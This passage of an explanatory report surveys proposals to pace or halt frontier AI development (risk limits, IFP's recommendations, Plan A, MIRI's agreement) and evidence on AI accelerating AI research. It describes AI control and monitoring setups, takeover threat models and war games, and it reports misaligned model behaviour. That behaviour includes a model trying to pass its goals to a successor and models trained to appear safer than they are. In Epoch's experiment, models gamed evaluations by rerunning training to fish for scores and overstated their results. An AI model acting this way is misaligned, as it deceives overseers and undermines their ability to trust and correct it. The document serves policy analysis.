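To enforce limits on using new models for AI research, auditors would have to examine what a new model was doing and decide whether it counted. Writing a training program clearly counts and answering a customer's tax question clearly does not, but a model could also speed up research by summarising scientific papers for an AI researcher or repairing the company's general software. A company might even have its new model write instructions for the old one. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw the line with practice. To simplify the task, it suggests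 allowing safety research with new models only on compute whose results the company must publish.

### A limit on the risk itself

A slower pace is only a means of reducing danger, and the AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits the danger directly, if governments could run it well. Several independent assessors would have employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its operations in a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would combine the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and require each company to keep its estimated risk below a maximum.

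If a company caught a model trying to train its successor to share its goals, a compute minimum would let the company keep using that model as long as it stayed within its 5%. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their risk estimate, and the company would probably have to withdraw the model until it fixed the problem. The limit would also reward companies for choosing safer methods, even ones that needed ten times as much computation.

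As an illustration, the group supposes that going from an Automated Coder to AI that dominates the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that risk limits could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this is a risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

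Over 17 months, three companies have 51 company-months in which something could go wrong. If the risk in each is 1%, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%. Over the full 18 months, the total risk is 42%.

The total risk depends heavily on the number of companies and the length of the period. With six companies, or with three that take twice as long, a monthly limit of 1% would allow a total risk of about 64%. A slowdown could therefore increase the permitted risk unless the regulator also lowered the monthly limit. The government would do better to decide how much total risk the country will accept, then divide that among the companies and months.

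Even a 1% monthly risk of permanently losing human control over the future is extremely high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate. The group admits that 1% is enormous but thinks companies might struggle to get the risk even that low during an intelligence explosion.

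A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure a 1% risk of AI takeover. Aviation authorities can check their estimates against decades of accident data, but there have been no AI takeovers to check against. Two assessors could look at the same evidence and estimate the risk at 1% and 3%, and it might be impossible to show which was right. METR already assesses risks at AI companies, but the report the group cites contains no numerical estimates.

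Companies would exploit this uncertainty by pressing assessors to accept optimistic assumptions, and they might train their models to look safer than they are. A company could also keep its risk low from month to month while neglecting longer-term alignment research. A government could use the same uncertainty to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Such abuse is harder with compute shares, because the same number applies to every company.

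### Preparing first and slowing down only if necessary

IFP is more cautious about imposing limits. It finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but less evidence of how much this will accelerate progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If companies crossed the threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute into safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, progress could still be much faster than it is now.

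IFP wants early measures to target only serious and irreversible harms and to be worth having even if the danger never appears. They should not slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. IFP makes 23 recommendations on this basis.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies share data on how far they have automated research (1). Congress requires disclosure of risk management, incidents and the rules companies train models to follow, and protects whistleblowers (2). |
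| Government expertise | Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year (3). The White House divides responsibilities among agencies (4). Intelligence agencies track foreign AI and threats to US companies (5). |
| Risk strategy | CAISI writes guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress (6). |
| Verification technology | A consortium of government and industry develops tools (7), sets up hardware testbeds (8), offers prizes (9) and builds a fully verifiable data centre (10). Federal research agencies fund more work (11), and intelligence agencies learn to monitor compute without other countries' cooperation (12). |
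| Resilience | The government invests in defences against cyberattacks (13) and biological threats (14). |
| The US lead | The government tightens controls on chipmaking equipment (15) and chips (16), counters distillation (17), tracks chip sales (18) and sets standards for protecting weights (19). Congress secures enough electricity (20) and makes sure companies can build data centres (21). |
| International cooperation | The United States develops guidelines with China (22), and national AI institutes work together on risk and verification (23). |

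IFP would give the central role to CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI would place staff inside frontier companies and have direct access to senior officials. Its guidelines would cover the thresholds for unacceptable risk, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how a company should divide its resources between capabilities and safety.

None of the 23 recommendations would force a company to slow down. IFP does not claim that automation already justifies moving resources away from AI research, and it does not ask companies to commit to the guidelines. This makes the plan much easier to pass than Amodei's, but it could also leave the government with no legal power to respond to a crisis it recognises. New legislation could take months, during which the lab would complete several doublings at the fastest rates in the table.

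Some of the recommendations also conflict. More electricity and data centres would help the United States stay ahead of China, and a longer lead would give it more room to slow down. But if its companies used the extra compute for research, they would reach the dangerous period sooner.

### How much one country can do alone

A US law would not bind Chinese companies, so the delay it could provide depends on how far ahead the United States is. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. If each 90-day wait delayed the frontier by its full length, a year would allow four waits.

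This calculation is favourable to pacing because it assumes that Chinese companies could not quickly replace what they now copy. Amodei himself says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If the lead is six months, two full waits would use it up. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. It also argues that a lead means little while a foreign state can steal the best models, so companies that slowed down and improved their security might end up further ahead.

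The other worry is that an administration with the power to stop a company's research could use it to favour allies or take control of the technology. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary and secret decisions. A president can already block a model without such a process, as happened in June 2026, when the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. A law could therefore limit this power as well as extend it, if it set out the grounds for decisions and let companies challenge them.

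Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would need the signature of Trump, who in September rejected the calls for a slowdown. State laws don't need his signature, and Amodei intends his principles for states too. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its options. But Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, so a state that tried to set the pace of AI research would probably have to defend its rule in court.

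## The view that countries should stop together, before or at human-expert level

People who take the most restrictive view of pacing conclude that countries have to stop together, because a national law restrains only the companies it covers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

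Proponents disagree about where to stop. The AI Futures Project would let AI advance slowly to the level of the best human experts, then hold it there while AIs at that level help make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would stop well below that level because they doubt that anyone could trust such AIs with the job.

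### Plan A: a slow climb, then a pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends the course the story describes, and so calls it Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. The new president proposes a deal to China in 2029, and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a deliberately crude first year. Both countries declare their large holdings of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, but companies can keep running their existing models. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most of the world has by then joined the arrangement, which its members call the Consortium.

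In the scenario, training resumes in 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies would still train and sell the models, but under a capability ceiling that the United States and China would raise at the same rate. In 2035, about five years later than it would have without a deal, AI matches or surpasses the top experts in every field. Its capabilities then stay at that level until 2040, when regulators start to loosen the limits.

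The pause limits how capable the AIs are but not how many can run. If the compute available to run them doubled every year, the number of AI workers would grow 32-fold between 2035 and 2040.

The plan sets four principles for the years after 2030. Countries slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. They publish almost all AI research. They let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. They also try to ensure that if the deal collapses, nobody can race faster than they could before it began.

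### Publishing the research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". He gave the details in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that train models would publish live logs of their activity, showing how each model was built and what its developers did to align it. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. The weights would stay secret because anyone who had them could undo the training that makes a model refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon.

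Government auditors could inspect the logs instead, and some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that would probably be enough. Kokotajlo objects that a company could do a lot of forbidden work between monthly visits. An auditor might also fail to recognise a dangerous training run disguised as alignment research, whereas a rival's engineers reading the same logs would have a strong reason to complain. Publishing the logs would also make it harder for a company or a president to give a model hidden loyalties.

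The drawback is that a secret project could also read the logs and copy the methods, and the Consortium can't take back an algorithm once others have read it. It therefore tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which need data centres it can switch off, and as little as possible from better algorithms.

### Destroying the new data centres

Building more data centres during the deal makes a breakdown more dangerous. Suppose the leading companies were a year away from superintelligence when the deal began in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks that by 2033 they might have enough extra chips to get there in a month if the deal broke down. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also modelled intelligence explosions, calls this the "dry tinder" problem, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

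Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would presumably destroy its own chips before the other side's troops arrived. The hope is that losing machines on foreign soil would be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing near Washington.

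Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cannot see Canadian voters agreeing to this. Kokotajlo would pick another country, and expects some to compete for the money and influence. A harder problem is that carrying out the threat would do more economic damage each year. Kokotajlo wants it to do enough damage that nobody uses it in a quarrel over tariffs. But by the mid-2030s most of the economy would run on those data centres, and a president might tolerate a serious violation to avoid losing them.

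### What is supposed to happen during the pause

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take much longer than the few months that a US lead over China would allow. One reason is that tests may miss a misaligned model's hidden goals. Another is that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design.

The pause is meant to provide this time and a very large workforce. Its first stage relies on control, or preventing AIs from doing harm even if they try to. The AIs work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams keep trying to break the defences. The pause comes before superintelligence because these measures would not contain one.

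Researchers then use these AIs to make the next ones more honest, until they have some they can trust with alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would finish in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do so in a few years. The best outcome would be a new kind of AI whose safety people could prove mathematically. If alignment remained unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

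The scenario ends with people giving AIs final control over such things as nuclear weapons, a step many readers will find harder to accept than the pause. People do this once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, so that no leader can start a war or stage a coup. Elected politicians still decide ordinary policy, but by then people could no longer shut all the AIs down even if they wanted to.

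The authors call Plan A only "the least bad plan we currently know of" because they still see serious risks in it. Eli Lifland, one of the six, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% if companies race. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. These are personal judgements, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

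### An agreement that would stop much earlier

The MIRI agreement, drafted in November 2025, would stop AI development well before AI reached the level of human experts. It would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models.

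To stop secret training, the agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would produce a model that would take 243 times as much compute to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Eventually people might be able to train dangerous models on home computers,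 which no government could monitor without intruding on everyone.

The agreement would therefore also forbid research on more capable general models and on anything that would make cheating easier, while exempting specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The drafters dislike banning research but think a halt would fail without a ban. They expect interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to reveal most violations, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

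The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Under the proposal, countries would lift it only when alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on what works for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. They might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

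Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. It could then escalate to whatever means its members had "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or force. The drafters hope the coalition would rarely need to do this, since one led by the United States and China could offer other countries security and access to AI.

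The draft agreement aims to stop development before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, and it mainly restricts training. According to its drafters, if such a model already existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would be more invasive. AI is now dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, so an agreement made now would probably need those extra controls.

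### Aguirre's case against one combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI systems based on their properties rather than their size. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties can be very useful. A program that predicts protein shapes may far outperform any biologist, but it can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A system with all three properties could replace people in most of what they do, without needing their direction.

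This would allow much more than a low compute limit would, because companies could keep building powerful specialised tools. It is harder to enforce, because autonomy is a matter of degree and a company can easily turn a chatbot into an agent. The agents that leading companies use for research already have all three properties to a considerable degree, so governments would have to decide where to set the limit.

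### Where the two plans differ

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | All new training for about a year from 2029; all gains in capability from 2035 | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence |
| Level of AI at the main halt | Top human experts in every field | Below AI that could automate AI research |
| Length of the halt | Five years, or longer if alignment is unsolved | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
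| Who decides on a restart | The Consortium's governments, chiefly the United States and China | An executive council, at first only the United States and China |
| What happens if a party leaves | Its rival can destroy the data centres it has built since the deal | Sanctions, then action to disrupt its AI work |

The main disagreement is about whether AI can help to align its successors. The MIRI team argues that early human-level AIs may not be clever enough to solve alignment quickly, and that those clever enough would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to be confident that the AIs were either honest or under control, and the team doubts that anyone could be. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but still sees some value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

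Supporters of Plan A worry more that a long halt would collapse. Alexander points out that the main treaties limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after 20 years in which nobody had solved alignment, the race would restart with better technology. A country might also have hidden 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the open projects should use that time to stay ahead.

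This argument also counts against Plan A, which needs its own deal to last from 2029 to 2040. For the last five of those years, every member would have AI capable of building better AI and would have to refrain from using it that way. The MIRI team admits that its own agreement could also fail. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A country that left could also move quickly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place.

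### Whether governments would agree

According to Hamamoto, Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 3% to 15%; 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders currently have little reason to sign a deal, because they probably believe time is on their side. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI, or realised that the US advantage in chips would keep them behind. But a US government that was sure of winning would have less reason to offer a deal, and Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one.

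Kokotajlo replies to sceptics that political limits can change very quickly, as they did when the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's models. The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. Players quite often agreed on a worldwide shutdown, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped, when it was too late. The games are weak evidence about real governments, since people who agree to play probably take the danger more seriously than most ministers.

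About ten of the games began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A. These games went better on average, but not always well. In roughly two of them, governments limited the compute for AI development without making the research public. The limits were so tight that alignment research also made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

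Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of Plan A, thinks it puts too much weight on the race with China, since many Americans want strict rules whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo now partly agrees and would have the United States regulate its own companies first, then approach China if it raced ahead. The MIRI team also proposes building up gradually, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust. It believes leaders would act if they understood there was even a 10% chance of human extinction. That seems optimistic, given how the current administration has responded to such warnings.

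The journalist Timothy Lee does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and finds the whole scenario implausible. Thezvi considers this the best objection in some ways, and says that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A.

### Who would hold the power

Both plans would give governments a great deal of power over research. Under Plan A, they would decide which algorithms were safe and how much compute a company could use. The MIRI agreement would put AI chips under central supervision and track researchers, and its drafters acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers.

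Supporters of a joint stop reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Governments could limit abuse of the agreement by defining its powers narrowly and having several countries oversee them. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A spreads power because, without an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead of its rivals cannot turn that lead into dominance, and because published training logs let outsiders see whose interests a model serves.

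These replies are persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is 50 years away, governments would be watching researchers for decades to prevent a distant danger. Plan A also does not rule out dictatorship. In one of the project's war games, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Other countries would also have much less say than the two leaders. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. In the scenario, governments pay out much of the income from permits for compute and robots. By 2035 each American adult receives about $1 million a year, while people elsewhere receive an average of $9,000. The authors call this a concession to political reality and do not consider it fair.

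### What the world would give up

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Semafor. He added that people could enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoided its risks. In Plan A's scenario, AI still cures diseases and takes over most jobs, and the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Thezvi thinks these forecasts are too optimistic, but that the plan would still make sense with much less growth.

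The MIRI agreement requires a larger sacrifice, and its drafters say openly that it gives up beneficial AI. The world would keep its existing AI models, which are worth a lot. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI never improved again, these models would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

If superintelligence could prevent every death, then by the earlier calculation 0.75% of the world's population would die for each year it was delayed. Removing a 10% risk of extinction would then justify a halt of up to about 13 years, and a halt of several decades would lose more lives than it saved. If superintelligence would prevent only a million deaths a year, even a century's halt would be justified. This calculation counts only people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer halt in either case.

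### How far diplomacy has got

Governments have not agreed to anything like either plan. In September 2026 the United States and China arranged a hotline for AI incidents, which can stop an accident from turning into a conflict but does not slow AI development.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

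The hotline and shared alerts resemble the trust-building measures the MIRI team would start with. A full agreement would take far longer. Plan A allows until 2029 to reach one, but Kokotajlo expects events to move faster than in the scenario and sees a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

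## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is already making AI research much faster, companies may automate it fully before governments have agreed on anything. If it is not, governments have more time, and a waiting period for new models would set companies back little. Researchers have tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code AI writes, surveys of staff, tests of what models can do alone, and how quickly new models improve. Their estimates range from no significant speed-up to a twelvefold one, partly because they measure different things.

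### Eight times as much code

According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. OpenAI has made similar claims. The news site The Decoder reports that token output per OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, based on a fairly vague prompt.

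This does not mean that research goes eight times faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-day project writing code, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes half a day instead of five, but the researcher still spends five days choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. The project takes 5.5 days, so research is about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast.

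This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They might instead write far more code because it takes less effort, for instance by testing ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR uses a standard economic formula that allows for this. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M, and coding used to take a share β of researchers' time (not the β of the growth model), their output rises by a factor of M^β. If researchers write eight times as much code and used to spend half their time coding, each gets about 2.8 times as much done.

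| Speed-up in coding | Speed-up in research if the mix of work stays the same | Speed-up in research if extra code can partly replace other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |

Anthropic's figure suggests that researchers' mix of work has changed. If they had kept the old mix, the amount of code could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Some of the new code may be worth little, though. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that could bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People at METR also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

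Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The formula gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, so a 2.8-fold rise in what each researcher can do makes research as a whole about 1.8 times faster. This matches the simpler example only by coincidence. Kwa offers the estimate as a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

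### Asking the people who do the work

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times for the increase in the value of their work, and 3 times for the increase in speed. People may well finish three times as many tasks without producing three times as much value, since the extra tasks are often less important.

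Such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They were using early 2025 tools and had little practice with them, so the result is weak evidence about productivity now, but it shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

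A controlled trial avoids this by randomly assigning the tasks on which developers may use AI, then comparing completion times. METR started a larger one in August 2025 but later judged the data unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refused were probably those AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join.

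### What models can do alone

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a month of full-time work in about ten more months.

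Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning improves models most easily on tasks of this kind. When a model fails half the time, someone also has to find out which attempts failed. So a long time horizon is good evidence that AI can do more of the engineering, but weak evidence about how much faster a whole research project goes.

Time horizons are getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long people take to complete it, and timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take 27 hours would require 3,240 hours of skilled work. If the time horizon doubles every few months, the tasks may be too easy soon after METR finishes preparing them. Tasks without a checkable answer also need expert judges.

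METR did include some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, and they were improving at the tasks that are hard to score.

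### Two attempts at original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had not seen the paper that introduced this technique and could not use the internet.

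On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after Epoch corrected for that and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, only 15% remained. Sol seems to have achieved even this by reusing existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups also overstated their results.

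This makes AI less useful as a researcher than its scores imply, because a person has to check everything it reports. But the test is also hard, because Epoch chose a technique that had worked, and most human researchers would probably fail to match it with the same budget too. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but still did not match the original paper, so carrying out a known idea is also difficult.

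In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce whole papers. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

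The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed their approach, and they finished with time left and less than half of the model budget spent. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

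Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but their objections were basic enough that these biases probably did not change the outcome.

Both experiments are good evidence that the AI of mid-2026 could not replace leading researchers. But they don't rule out that it could speed up those researchers' work, since a person can supply the judgement the agents lacked and leave the engineering to the agents. Finding out whether this is happening requires evidence from inside an AI company.

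### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to answer this question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

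The published case that AI is speeding up AI research relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the drop is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high.

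METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of them may be success with reinforcement learning, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues made progress easier for a given amount of effort, whoever was doing the research.

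Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR's conclusion is more credible than a company's own claim because METR took no payment and was free to disclose these cuts, but it is still a judgement by a few people about unpublished data.

Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its best estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

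Some public data appear to contradict METR. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the clearest evidence comes from models Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, progress could look like a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by the old rate of improvement. A separate Epoch AI analysis found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up.

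### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of research, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than double. In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace meant an 81-fold gain in one year. If compute still grows only threefold, the other 27-fold has to come from better algorithms. Algorithms usually improve threefold a year, so a 27-fold gain would normally take three years.

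Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more labour it would take to triple algorithmic progress with the same chips in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If labour and experimental compute matter equally, it would take about nine times as much. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold because the easy ideas also run out sooner. This is as if each researcher had ten working days for every actual day. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

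The effect looks much smaller when estimated from the amount of code. Under the same assumptions, Kwa's 2.8-fold gain would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.7 and overall progress by about 1.3. Kwa used data from the spring, and Claude has since taken over larger parts of the research, so the gain may have grown. If it has not, either METR's estimate is too high or AI helps with much more than code. The staff reports cannot settle which explanation is right, because developers badly misjudged their own speed in the earlier trial.

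It still seems likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because the test scores and METR's inside view both suggest it and the growth in code is consistent with it. Whether the speed-up is closer to 1.3 times or 2 times is much less certain. A doubling would be strong evidence against the view that a chip shortage prevents any large speed-up. Davidson adds that a shortage could still slow research later, and so considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before.

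### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at the company. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

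On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then, the lab had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a large share of the work just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. But more frequent releases do not by themselves show faster progress, since each could be a smaller step, and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to replace the one in the report. The October finding is therefore better evidence about Google, at least up to that month. It also shows that a speed-up at Anthropic need not apply to the whole industry.

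### Fast and slow forecasts

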